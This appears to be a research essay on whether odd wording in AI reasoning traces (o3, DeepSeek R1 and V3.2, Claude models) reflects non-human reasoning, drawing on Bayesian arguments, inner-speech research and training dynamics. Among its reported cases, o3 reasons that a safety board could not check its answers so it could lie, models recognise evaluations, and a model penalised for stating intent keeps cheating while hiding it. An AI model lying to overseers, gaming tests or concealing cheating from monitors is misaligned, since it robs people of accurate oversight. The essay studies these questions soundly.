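In both cases the odds start at 1 to 4. A factor of 20 raises them to 5 to 1, while a factor of 1.2 raises them only to 1.2 to 4. The columns differ only in how often a model with a human-like procedure writes oddly, so someone shocked by o3's traces still needs to ask how often such a model would produce something similar.

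The starting probability also matters. If it were 1% instead of 20%, a factor of 20 would raise it to only 17%. Poldrack makes the starting probability depend on the task, and this seems right for models too. A puzzle with five events can be solved easily by elimination, so there is little reason to expect non-human thinking there, and more reason to expect it on a problem that no person has solved.

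The Bayes factor probably varies with the kind of oddness. People often clip their sentences, so clipped sentences can't be strong evidence. Repeating "disclaim" a dozen times is rare in human writing, but it isn't clear why a non-human procedure would involve it either, and an accident of training could add it to any procedure. Poldrack found that smaller brain regions gave stronger evidence. A cube 4 mm wide had a Bayes factor of 4.5, against 1.7 for a cube 40 mm wide in the same part of the brain. "Odd style" is similarly broad, covering abbreviations, Chinese words and random strings. A narrower clue, such as an intermediate result that no familiar method would produce, could be much stronger evidence, though it would no longer be a matter of style.

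Adding more examples doesn't help much. The factors for separate passages can be multiplied only if the passages are independent given the procedure. If they are, ten odd passages with a factor of 1.2 each give a combined factor of about 6.2, which is moderate evidence. But if a model picked up "vantage" as a verbal habit during training, the habit will appear in all ten, so the passages aren't independent.

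Poldrack could count cases because researchers had set the tasks and knew which ones involved language. Doing the same for traces would require a large collection in which other evidence had already established the procedure each model used. No such collection exists, so any factor for traces is a guess. Guest and Martin also warn that probabilities can't make an inference sound if the causal relationship it assumes doesn't exist. Justifying a high factor therefore requires a reason, based on how models learn, to expect odd words and non-human procedures to occur together.

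### A common cause for odd words and odd procedures

Odd wording might be evidence of a non-human procedure even if the procedure doesn't produce the wording, because training might cause both. Similarly, a falling barometer is good evidence of a storm even though it doesn't cause one, because low air pressure causes both.

*On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* explains why the wording of traces might drift by comparing it to change in human languages. The Old English *gesælig* meant something like "blessed", then came to mean "innocent", "pitiable" and "foolish", and is now "silly". This took about a thousand years because at every stage children had to understand their parents and merchants their customers. A trace has no listener who needs to understand it, and outcome-based rewards don't depend on its wording.

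The reward also doesn't depend on whether a person would take the same steps. If a model's wording has moved far from human writing, training was evidently strong enough to move it, and the same training acted on the model's procedures. This common-cause argument is stronger than inferring strange thought directly from strange text. It also avoids the objection that odd text, such as the repetitions of "disclaim", may contribute nothing to the reasoning.

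The argument requires wording and procedure to respond to training in a similar way. Guest and Martin borrow an example from the philosopher of science John Norton. The melting point of one sample of a chemical element holds for every sample, but the melting point of one piece of wax doesn't hold for all wax, because waxes are mixtures. A model may be more like wax, with wording that training changes easily and procedures that are harder to change.

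Before reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing, including worked solutions to many kinds of problem, so it picks up human methods as well as human words. 1a3orn, replying to a commenter, asked why a model would build a private code out of choices between "robust", "reasonable" and "smart" when these words already have usefully different meanings in English. Similarly, a model that can already solve a puzzle by elimination has little need for another method. But this only shows where reinforcement learning starts. For the common-cause argument, it matters more that changes in wording and changes in procedure differ in how much they harm performance.

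Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the puzzle about five events. In four it calls the drill "drill" and in four it calls it "harbour", and it succeeds three times out of four with each word. The average reward is 0.75, so each success gets +0.25 and each failure −0.75. The total for each word is zero, so neither becomes more likely. In another group, "harbour" might happen to appear in four successes and "drill" in only two. The totals would then be +1 and −1, and "harbour" would become more likely although it is no better. Over thousands of updates, chance differences like this could change the vocabulary a great deal without lowering the reward.

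Now suppose the two halves differ in procedure. The model succeeds in three of four attempts with elimination, but in only one of four with a new method it has barely learned. Measured against the average of 0.5, elimination gets a total of +1 and the new method gets −1. This difference isn't due to luck, so it will tend to recur until the model either drops the new method or gets good at it. A new word can persist as long as it does no harm, but a new procedure has to work well enough to compete with the existing ones. A model could therefore have a bizarre vocabulary and entirely conventional methods.

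The same calculation also allows a model to change its method without changing its vocabulary. If an unfamiliar method works better than elimination, every round of training will favour it. How often reinforcement learning creates new procedures is an empirical question, but in either case, the amount of drift in the wording would not reliably measure drift in the procedure.

Some evidence suggests that models rewarded only for results can develop familiar methods. In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quoted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that such models "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans", such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. This counts against the idea that models' procedures drift away from human ones as soon as nothing constrains them. However, people recognise these strategies by reading the traces, so the evidence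 depends on taking the text of the traces at face value.

### From plain English to human-like thinking

The same reasoning applies to plain traces, which can be weak evidence of human-like thinking even when odd traces are strong evidence of non-human thinking. Suppose again that odd text accompanies 60% of non-human procedures and 3% of human-like ones. Plain text then accompanies 40% of non-human procedures and 97% of human-like ones. The Bayes factor in favour of a human-like procedure is 97 divided by 40, or about 2.4, which is weak by the usual convention. Seeing a plain trace would lower the probability of a non-human procedure from 20% to 9%. If odd text instead accompanies 50% of human-like procedures, the factor is 1.25 and the probability falls only to 17%.

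A plain trace is good evidence of human-like thinking only if models with non-human procedures seldom write plainly, and there are several reasons to doubt that. A person can list all 120 orders of five events in perfect English. Models also sometimes give fluent explanations that misdescribe how they reached an answer. Plain English may also be left over from the text a model started with, even if its procedure has since changed. In a comment on 1a3orn's post, emanuelr noted that common training algorithms discourage a model from straying far from its original behaviour, and gave the example of a simulated lunar lander that keeps firing its rockets at random after landing because it began training with random behaviour.

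Kambhampati and colleagues criticize people who see human thought in traces, and fluent traces encourage this more than garbled ones do. Someone who dismisses o3's odd words because wording and procedure can vary independently can't treat Claude's ordinary English as proof that it reasons like a person. Both inferences need evidence about the procedure beyond the style of the trace.

Training for readability further weakens the inference from plain text to human-like thinking. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for using words from the target language, and a developer could also reward clear prose in general. If this made every trace read well regardless of the underlying procedure, plain text would be equally likely under human-like and non-human procedures. The Bayes factor would be 1, so clear prose would give a reader no evidence about which kind of procedure the model used.

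## Odd traces read as human shorthand

It is fairer to compare reasoning traces with what people say to themselves or scribble while working on a problem than with published prose. Writers cut the false starts, half-finished sums and sudden doubts about a minus sign before they publish.

### What private thought looks like on paper

In *Thought and Language* (1934), the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave the classic account of inner speech, the silent talk that people direct at themselves. He argued that it grows out of conversation. Young children talk aloud to themselves while they play or draw. Vygotsky found that this talk becomes harder for others to follow between the ages of about three and seven, and he believed that it then goes silent and becomes inner speech.

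Vygotsky thought that inner speech drops the subject of a sentence and keeps the predicate, which is what the speaker says about the subject. People do the same aloud when they share a context. Passengers waiting for a tram can just say "Coming" when they see it. People talking to themselves always know the subject, so they can nearly always leave it out. Vygotsky took a more extreme example from *Anna Karenina*, where Levin chalks only the first letter of each word of a long question on a card table and Kitty works out the whole sentence.

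Vygotsky also thought that words in inner speech take on private senses. A word picks up associations from the situations in which someone has used it, until they would need many more words to explain it to anyone else. o3's use of "watchers" is similar on a small scale.

Later research suggests that inner speech varies more than this. *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool* (Fernyhough and Borghi, 2023) describes a range from condensed fragments to full sentences and imagined conversations. In a questionnaire study, *The varieties of inner speech* (McCarthy-Jones and Fernyhough, 2011), only a minority of students recognised the condensed kind in themselves. However, people may not be good judges of this, because stopping to inspect a thought may expand it.

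Think-aloud experiments avoid some of that difficulty. Ericsson and Simon set out the method in *Protocol Analysis* (1984). Participants say whatever passes through their minds while they solve a problem, and the experimenter speaks only to remind them to keep talking. The experimenter doesn't ask them to explain their thoughts, because explaining can change how people solve the problem. The researchers then transcribe the recording word for word.

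The results can be hard to read. In a puzzle that Newell and Simon used in *Human Problem Solving* (1972), each letter in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT stands for a digit, and D is 5. One student said, "Two L's equal an R. Of course I'm carrying a 1." The step is correct, though it sounds like nonsense to anyone who hasn't seen the puzzle. The two Ds make 10, so a 1 carries into the next column, where L + L + 1 gives R. R must therefore be odd.

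Ericsson also illustrated the method with transcripts of one person multiplying 36 by 24 twice, a week apart. The first time, the person said "4 times 6 is 24, 4, carry the 2". The second time, the person said only "4, carry the 2" for the same step. The person was still doing long multiplication but had stopped mentioning part of it.

Even these transcripts probably make thought look tidier than it is. In the typology of strange traces, 1a3orn suggests that people put less nonsense into words than models do, because babbling is embarrassing and people can keep their incoherence in private thought. By the standard of these transcripts, clipped sentences, abbreviations and private word meanings are fairly normal, but Vygotsky's account doesn't predict o3's long repetitions.

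### Abbreviations that save nothing

A trace could resemble human notes by coincidence. DeepSeek penalised long traces when it trained V3.2, so the model might have developed a compressed code of its own, which would get harder to read as training continued. 1a3orn's study of V3.2 tested this idea by counting tokens, using puzzles about the order of events. 1a3orn could generate new puzzles that the model had almost certainly never seen, but they require only a narrow kind of reasoning.

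The model's abbreviations mostly take at least as many tokens as the words they replace. If the model were compressing its thoughts, they should take fewer. "Dog" and "Fish" take one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" take two each. "Cat" and "Bird" take one token whether or not the model shortens them. 1a3orn also took a 92-token passage and wrote out only the shortened words in full, which reduced it to 89 tokens.

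A person who writes "Fs" for "Fish" saves two letters. A language model saves nothing, because its vocabulary already stores common words as single tokens. The simplest explanation is that V3.2 learned the abbreviations from people's notes, where they occur alongside missing verbs and cramped lists. The length penalty may then have favoured the whole style, including the useless abbreviations, because dropping a verb does save a token.

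1a3orn's token counts are evidence against the idea that the model abbreviates to be brief, but they come from a single 92-token passage. The abbreviations might still help in some way that token counts don't measure. For example, "Dg" can only mean the event in the puzzle, while "dog" also brings to mind an animal.

Chinese words in traces usually make sense in context, but 1a3orn has occasionally seen a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. The LessWrong user faul_sname pointed out an example in which a model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("don't know either"). Both 到 and 道 are pronounced *dào*. People who type Chinese on an English keyboard usually spell the sound in pinyin, the standard romanisation, and then choose from a list of characters, so it is easy to pick the wrong one in a hurry. A language model doesn't use a keyboard, so it presumably learned the error from text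 typed by people who do. The error would serve no purpose in a language designed for efficiency.

These errors show where the text came from, but a model could still put borrowed text to a new use. 1a3orn also reports reading hundreds of traces from other open models and finding imitations of human shorthand throughout, though this is a personal impression, not a measurement. One commenter accepted the argument about V3.2 but objected that no human notes resemble o3's strangest passages, and suspected that o3's language had drifted because nothing constrained it. 1a3orn thought this unlikely but conceded that the study contained no argument against it. Token counts can rule out a more efficient language but not random drift, which needn't make a language more efficient.

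### Terse proofs from the 2025 Olympiad

Another test of the comparison with shorthand is whether an expert can expand the text into complete steps. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and published its proofs. The proofs are final answers, so they don't show the model's trace, but their clipped sentences and stray remarks of approval are closer in style to working notes than to a textbook.

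Experts could check the proofs. Three former Olympiad medallists graded each one independently and had to agree on its score, for a total of 35 out of 42 points. OpenAI chose the graders, and the Olympiad's own coordinators did not mark the proofs, but anyone can now look for gaps in them.

The usual solution to Problem 1 shows why terse writing needn't prevent this. In the problem, $n$ lines must cover a triangular grid with $n$ points along each side. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle, and contestants must work out how many of the lines can be sunny. The boundary has $3n-3$ points. A line that doesn't run along a side meets the boundary in at most two of them, so $n$ such lines cover at most $2n$. When $n$ is 4 or more, $2n$ is less than $3n-3$, so at least one line must run along a side. That line isn't sunny, and removing it leaves the same problem with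 $n-1$ lines. Repeating this step reduces $n$ to 3, which can be checked by hand.

In shorthand, the main step might read "Bdry 3n−3. Non-side line ≤ 2. 2n < 3n−3, so side line. Drop, n−1." A trained contestant could easily expand this, because each fragment stands for a step they already know how to justify.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think earned the same 35 points on the same problems, and the Olympiad's coordinators found most of its solutions easy to follow. Mathematicians could verify both sets of proofs despite the difference in style. But a competition proof, unlike a trace, has to satisfy a grader, so the proofs are weak evidence that experts could expand the model's traces in the same way.

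### Words that changed meaning during training

The strongest evidence against simple imitation comes from words that look ordinary. Semantic drift is a gradual change in what a word means in a model's traces during training. In their post for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for it in successive versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

They were studying what they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone may grade or monitor it even though the task's story doesn't mention it. The name comes from tabletop games, where players metagame when they choose a move using knowledge their characters don't have. As training went on, o3 used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and a growing share of those uses referred to graders or overseers outside the story.

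Human notes don't explain this wording well. Students don't normally call an examiner "the aggregator", and there is nothing here like V3.2's typing errors to suggest a human source. The change also happened while the model was training on tasks, when its wording could move away from the text it started with.

However, some of the change may be in what o3 wrote about, not in what the words meant. Over the same stretch of training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 said it might be being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. If a model writes about graders more often, any word that can refer to a grader will do so more often too. "Watchers" already means people who watch, so o3 may have been using it in nearly its normal sense. "Scoreboard" and "aggregator" are harder to explain this way. It would help to know whether o3 increasingly chose "scoreboard" over "grader" when it meant a grader.

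"Redwood" is a clearer case. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it reported that the model sometimes recognised an evaluation but wrongly attributed it to other organisations, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya doubt that this was necessarily a mistake, given how loosely the model uses the name. If they are right, experienced evaluators misunderstood a grammatical English sentence made up of words they knew. Readers can see that something is wrong with "disclaim disclaim" but not with "watchers", which helps explain why the drifting words took so much manual review to find.

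The reasoning around these words is often easy to follow, though. In one test, o3 had answered a survey in private and then had to give a copy of its answers to a safety review board. It wrote that the board apparently couldn't check, so it could lie, and then that a "hidden evaluation" might compare the two sets of answers. A dishonest employee might reason the same way. But readable steps don't always explain what the model does, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found traces in which the model misbehaved and the text gave no clear reason.

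The drifting words are therefore evidence against the claim that models merely copy their shorthand from people, but traces could still work like human shorthand, since people's private vocabularies also shift with use. A glossary would probably make "aggregator" readable, but someone would first have to notice that the word needed an entry.

### Whether drift is the default

Bronson Schoen, a co-author of both the metagaming post and the scheming study, debated these findings with 1a3orn and nostalgebraist in the comments on 1a3orn's study. Schoen argued that outcome-based reinforcement learning will produce semantic drift unless developers act to prevent it. 1a3orn replied that new jargon, such as "watchers" for the grader, doesn't make a new language, and that bored nine-year-olds could invent more of it in five minutes. nostalgebraist argued that o3 is an outlier.

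Schoen and 1a3orn were partly arguing about different things. Schoen said nobody was claiming that models invent an alien language from nothing, and attributed o3's long repetitions to its later safety training. Schoen also pointed out that personal notes and the languages of isolated communities drift. Schoen worries that drift makes it harder for people to spot misbehaviour in a trace. The "Redwood" example supports this concern even if 1a3orn is right that a few new terms are far from being a language.

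They also disagreed about how much evidence there is beyond o3. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models partly on o3's traces. If so, GPT-5 inherited "marinade" and "illusions" from o3, and they aren't a second case of drift. The remaining evidence was *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, in which Jozdien tested 14 models and found that many often wrote hard-to-read text. Some of the most striking examples came from DeepSeek's R1.

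nostalgebraist then repeated the R1 experiment in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, using the same code but a different company's servers. R1 answered 100 science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored the traces for illegibility. The average fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no trace scored above 5, whereas the original paper had put 29.4% of them above 7. Accuracy improved too, with wrong answers falling from 40.3% to 28.8%. On the questions that had originally produced the least readable traces, the error rate fell from 78% to 48%.

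This strongly suggests that a faulty set-up caused much of R1's token soup. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so there is no definitive version to compare against. Jozdien had earlier disputed the set-up explanation but found the new results "pretty convincing" and accepted that the paper's evidence didn't support some of its claims. Jozdien added that Schoen's position held up fairly well without the paper.

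Later evidence from Anthropic's models, which readers had often cited as examples of plain English, weakens the idea that o3 is an outlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's thinking text as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with jargon, telegraphic writing and, rarely, almost completely illegible passages. According to a passage from the card quoted in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, the illegible reasoning occurred in a few training environments during long attempts, with little sign of deceptive actions there.

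The most extreme example comes from a card puzzle. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted in *The Day an AI Invented Its Own Language* by the software company NashTech, the reasoning began in understandable language and gradually became incomprehensible in most of the long attempts near the end of training. One fragment reads "K♣→t2 ⟸ t2-dug ⟸ 4♥3♣→5♣". The system card doesn't name the game, but NashTech reports that readers gave the text to another Claude model, which identified the game as FreeCell, a form of solitaire with eight columns of cards and four holding cells.

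NashTech takes "t2" to be a holding cell, but the second column fits better, because the same passage mentions "t8-col" and FreeCell has only four cells. The fragment then reads from left to right as a chain of requirements. To move the king of clubs to column 2, the player must first dig out that column, which requires moving the four of hearts and the three of clubs onto the five of clubs. That last move is legal in FreeCell, where players build downwards in alternating colours. People often plan this way, working backwards from a goal. This decoding is a guess based on one short fragment, and longer passages may be less orderly, but it suggests that alien-looking text can record familiar steps.

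nostalgebraist had a more general objection to Schoen's position, which was that no trace seemed able to count against it. If a model writes oddly, that supports drift by default, and if it writes plainly, the developer may have used some undisclosed countermeasure. Schoen thought the same problem affected the other side. Outsiders don't know how Google or xAI trained their models, so clean traces from those models shouldn't count as evidence either way. Schoen also asked what 1a3orn and nostalgebraist would expect to see if they were wrong.

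The three positions suggest what evidence should change each one. Schoen should reconsider if developers trained a model for a long time on results alone, without tidying its traces at any stage, and its words kept their meanings. 1a3orn has offered to update on evidence from neither o3's descendants nor Jozdien's paper. The most damaging evidence would be a model from an unrelated family whose traces no glossary could turn back into English, especially if its private language also saved tokens or improved its answers. Mythos 5 may come from such a family, but the card-puzzle fragment seems to need only a glossary. nostalgebraist has asked for more information about which developers put pressure on their models' traces. If other developers all applied heavy pressure and OpenAI applied much less to o3, then o3 would look less like an accident and more like what happens when developers leave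 traces alone.

An experiment could address all three. Researchers would train base models from several unrelated families only on results, save versions during training, and ask readers what particular words meant without telling them which version wrote the text. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* comes fairly close to this design, but its models had already learned to imitate R1, and the oddities it reports are nonsensical tokens, which are much easier to notice than an ordinary word with a new meaning.

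## How training changes the style of a trace

A word with no meaning or function can still become more common during training because of how reinforcement learning assigns credit. In October 2025, 1a3orn proposed this as one of six explanations for odd text.

### How a useless word earns a reward

Suppose again that two of a model's eight attempts at a problem succeed, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Both successes contain a good idea that the failures lack, so the idea's total is +1.5. In both successes, the model also wrote "disclaim" five times just after the idea, and the same repetition appears in one of the failures. The repetition's total is 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.25, or +1.25. The algorithm uses only tokens and rewards, so it makes the repetition more likely by nearly as much as the idea.

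Training also links the repetition of "disclaim" to the good reasoning it appeared with, because it makes the word more likely after similar ideas. 1a3orn expects the repetition to return whenever the model reasons well in a similar way.

Over many problems, the luck should even out. If the repetition does nothing, it will appear in failures as well as successes, and its total will average about zero, so nothing removes the habit unless the reward includes a penalty for length. Once the model repeats itself in all eight attempts, the comparison can hardly affect the habit, because the eight numbers always add up to zero (here 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25).

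1a3orn calls such text a spandrel, an architectural term for the tapering space left between neighboring arches. In 1979, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin applied the term to traits that evolved only as by-products of other traits. If odd text is a spandrel, deleting it should do little or no harm.

Jozdien, commenting on the typology, expected deleting the odd words to do slightly more harm than that, because the model has adapted to having them there and each extra token gives it another forward pass. On this view, the words still aren't part of the reasoning. Jozdien credited Caleb Biddulph with an earlier clear account of the idea, which Biddulph calls vestigial reasoning. It applies to fluent text too. For example, a model might learn early in training to check every sum twice because this catches mistakes. Later it gets the sums right the first time, but it still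 writes out the check because all its successful attempts included one, and a reader would take the check for part of the reasoning.

Schulz's example of filler tokens suggests that text without content can help. In Redwood Research's *recent llms can use filler tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of maths problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when the prompt also contained either the numbers from 1 to 300 or 300 words of dummy Latin. However, the experimenters supplied this filler, so the result doesn't show that models learn to write their own. Anthropic also thinks the benefit is limited, because the parallel computation that filler allows can't replace steps that each depend on the last.

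The best report of useless text becoming more common in a real training run is a passing remark in Meta's 2025 paper on its Code World Model, an open model for writing software. Gibberish usually lowers the reward, so it becomes rarer at first. But Meta found that "it can increase later when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced", especially on long software tasks in which the model acts as an agent. An increase on long tasks fits the credit-assignment account, since a single score may cover tens of thousands of tokens, which leaves more room for useless text to be rewarded along with the rest. The remark doesn't show whether the gibberish contributed anything, because "successful" describes the whole attempt.

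### Getting out of a rut, and getting tangled

Some filler might help a model abandon a failed approach. A model can't pause while it is reasoning, because it has to keep producing tokens, and its recent text strongly influences what it writes next. 1a3orn suggests that a few hundred junk tokens may weaken the old approach's influence enough for the model to find a new one. 1a3orn calls this "context refresh" and cites the passage in which o3 repeats itself, writes "Ok I'm going insane" and then reconsiders its approach.

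If odd text works as a context refresh, it should come in large blocks, and deleting it should leave the model with fewer fresh approaches, so that it solves fewer problems over several tries. Models that can use tools should also need odd text less, because a search result or an error message already interrupts the old line of thought.

o3's long repetitions do come in blocks. But nostalgebraist once asked o3 to work out the meaning of a string of its own favourite words, and the result looks less like a helpful break. The model tried several codes, wrote out the same phrase 14 times, told itself to think more simply and tried a letter-shift cipher. It then fell into several more loops of ten or so copies. The prompt itself contained the odd words, which probably made loops more likely than usual. Meta's remark is more awkward for the theory, because the gibberish grew most on software tasks,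 where models use tools all the time.

Odd text might also come from two learned habits that interfere with each other. In the Stroop effect, people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue, because they can't help reading the word. In a model, this kind of interference can only show up in the tokens. 1a3orn predicts that it will occur mainly on unusual questions, such as those combining two topics the model normally encounters separately. It shouldn't increase much over training, since practice gives the habits time to adjust to each other.

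The evidence on this is thin. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found less legible traces on harder questions, but a hard question isn't necessarily an unusual one. The result is also less reliable because a faulty set-up caused much of R1's garbled text. Interference also can't explain why the words "watchers" and "scoreboard" became steadily more common as o3's training continued.

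### A better language or just a different one

If a model were developing a language that suited its problems better than English, removing the new words should hurt its performance a great deal. 1a3orn also proposes a statistical test. In human languages, a word's frequency depends on its rank in roughly the way the Zipf–Mandelbrot law describes:

$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{(r+b)^a}$$

Here $r$ is 1 for the most common word, 2 for the next and so on, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that vary from one body of text to another. The law probably follows from very general principles, so a working private language should obey it too. The test would be more useful for ruling a language out than for confirming one, because the psychologist George Miller showed in 1957 that random typing would also produce "words" with a similar pattern of frequencies. But a trace that cycled through the same five words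 would clearly fail.

In tests on maths problems, length limits made small models that had learned to imitate R1 reason worse, and did not lead them to develop a new language. A limit ought to encourage a more efficient language, because a model that could say more in fewer tokens would keep its accuracy. When researchers set a limit of 50 tokens for every problem, the model mostly stopped doing useful calculations and learned to write exactly 50 tokens. When they lowered the limit gradually, the model shortened its answers to about 180 tokens and the text remained generally legible, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. Larger models might manage better.

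Wording can also drift without improving anything. Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's artificial intelligence lab saw this in 2017, when they trained chatbots to negotiate. Two bots had to divide a set of books, hats and balls, and each bot had its own private values for the items. The researchers first trained the bots to imitate nearly 6,000 negotiations between people, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for the value of the items they won. When both bots learned at once, their language moved away from English. In one exchange widely quoted in newspapers, a bot said "balls have zero to me to me to me" and kept repeating "to me".

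Facebook's researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they froze one bot as an imitator of human speech and let only the other learn. Some newspapers wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm. Dhruv Batra, who worked on the project, told *Fast Company* that "there was no reward to sticking to English language". He also suggested that repeating "the" five times might mean that the speaker wants five of something. Unlike a trace, the bots' messages had to make sense to another bot.

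In some runs, the researchers who trained the small models rewarded them for straying from their original behaviour, instead of penalising them as usual. In many of the traces, the model then solved the problem correctly in plain language and added hundreds of punctuation marks at the end. This was the easiest way to differ from the original behaviour, and it didn't change the reasoning. At a low sampling temperature, some of the models' traces stayed entirely readable despite the reward.

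DeepSeek found that R1 performed slightly worse when it was trained to use normal language. 1a3orn concludes that drift can't be the whole explanation for odd language, because reversing mere drift shouldn't hurt performance. That inference is reasonable but not very strong. A second training goal can slow progress on the first even when the two are unrelated, since each update to the network has to serve both.

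### Hiding from readers

1a3orn doubts that models write strangely to keep people from reading their thoughts, unless something in training depends on what the trace says, because otherwise training would not reward concealment. Concealment should also lead to more odd words in alignment tests, where a reader is likely to be looking for misbehaviour. But o3 uses its odd words more on science questions, where its rate for "marinade" was 8,344 times that of ordinary text, compared with 6,943 times in alignment tests. To explain this as concealment, one would have to assume that o3 also disguises its reasoning about science so that the disguise is less noticeable elsewhere.

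Odd words are also a poor way to hide intentions, because they attract attention. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for stating in its trace that it meant to cheat, it learned to keep cheating without saying so, and its traces became less informative but stayed fluent. Training that penalises what a trace says may therefore be more likely to produce innocent-looking English than gibberish.

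### Training that acts on the wording

o3's most famous passages seem to come from a stage of training that did work directly on its traces. After capabilities training, OpenAI put o3 through deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to imitate example traces that reason about written safety rules. Bronson Schoen later helped to release a few traces from a version of o3 saved before this stage. "Redwood" and other private terms were already common in them, but long repetitions such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were dramatically rarer. Schoen, who had not expected this, concluded that the worst repetitions in the final model were a direct result of safety training.

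The public can read only a handful of these traces, so outsiders have to rely largely on Schoen's account of the difference in rates. If the claim is right, we can learn very little from the repetitions about how rewarding only results affects reasoning. nostalgebraist also pointed out that the safety stage worked on o3's traces and made them less readable, so we can't assume that such work always makes traces more readable. Schoen replied that imitating examples and rewarding a trace for its content are different kinds of pressure, with different effects.

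The clearest case of pressure towards normal language is DeepSeek's extra reward for R1, which equalled the share of words in the target language. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times, and each attempt gets 1 point for a correct answer. Four attempts are entirely in English, so each scores 2 in total. In the other four, 5% of the words are Chinese, so each scores 1.95. DeepSeek's algorithm subtracts the average, 1.975, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.025, which gives the English attempts +1 and the mixed ones −1. When the model always solves a problem, a few Chinese words can therefore determine the whole update.

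DeepSeek compared training with and without this reward on a smaller model. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. With it, the language stayed consistent, maths scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower.

A developer can also get readable traces without rewarding them, by first training the model on readable examples. In supervised learning, a model learns to predict each token of an existing text, so it picks up the wording directly. Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models in the early training of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. Those earlier models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models trained with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Later models could inherit a tidy style long after that incentive was gone. nostalgebraist thinks that starting from readable examples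 may explain why recent Claude models' traces stayed readable through reinforcement learning, although the dense and occasionally illegible text of Mythos 5 suggests that the effect is limited.

Anthropic also gave some of its reward systems access to traces by mistake. In December 2025, it amended its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to say that it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the reward code read traces in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected tasks that involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

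Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier cases. Anthropic exposed Claude Opus 4's traces to reward systems, apparently because it hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this. A separate error affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training.

Anthropic revised its figures in August. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes the new estimates as 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. The estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than in April, perhaps because the new figures count only episodes that Anthropic trained on. The estimates could still rise, since Anthropic says it has repeatedly found new leaks after believing it had removed almost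 all of them.

The effect on style depends on how the reward system used the trace. A program that only runs tests on the model's code would ignore the trace even if it had access to it. But in some cases the reward came from a preference model, a network trained to score text by how much people would like it. Such a model could well favour clear and reasonable-sounding thoughts. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning significantly.

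Redwood Research doubts that these accidents are the main influence on Claude's traces. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, suspects that Claude models don't distinguish sharply between their thinking and their answers. If so, training that rewards polite, well-written answers will also make the thinking more polished, even when the thinking isn't scored. This explanation would apply to all of a model's training rather than a few per cent of it, but it is a guess from outside Anthropic.

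Anyone comparing Claude's traces with o3's is therefore partly comparing how two companies trained them. Claude's plain English may be inherited, or it may have spread from its answers. o3's private words may remain because nobody tidied its traces, and its repetitions may be an accidental effect of safety training. An odd trace need not come from training at all. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* found that much of R1's gibberish disappeared when the model ran on another company's servers.

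Differences in style are easier to interpret when two versions of one model differ in a single known way. DeepSeek's comparison comes closest to this. Its two versions differed greatly in wording but only slightly in scores, which suggests that most of the Chinese words were not essential to the reasoning. But similar scores don't show that the two versions solved the problems by the same steps.

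## Experiments that cut, reword or replace the odd text

Researchers can test whether odd text matters by changing it and checking whether the model still gets the right answer. They can delete the odd words, translate them into plain English, or replace them with something meaningless, such as a row of dots.

### What each result would mean

| Change to the odd text | If accuracy holds up | If accuracy falls |
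|---|---|---|
| Delete it | The model can do without it, so it is probably spandrel text | The model needs either the content or just the extra tokens |
| Replace it with dots | The model needs at most the extra tokens | The content probably matters |
| Reword it in plain English | Plain English works as well as the odd wording | The rewording has lost something |

Rewording alone can't separate private notation from useless text. Suppose the private-word solution to the puzzle about five events contained the line "Lantern velvet disclaim disclaim harbour", where "lantern" meant the lecture and "disclaim" did nothing. If a translator rewrote this as "Lecture, match, certainly, certainly, drill", the model would do as well as before, so the test wouldn't show which words were notation and which were padding. Only deleting words would show this, because the model can't solve the puzzle without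 the lecture but can without "disclaim".

If rewording lowers accuracy, the new version has failed to preserve something in the trace. The cause could be an unfamiliar procedure or a translator's mistake. For example, a translator without the glossary would probably ruin the private-word solution, even though it records ordinary elimination. Successful rewording doesn't prove that the procedure is human-like either, since the list of all 120 orders would work in any language.

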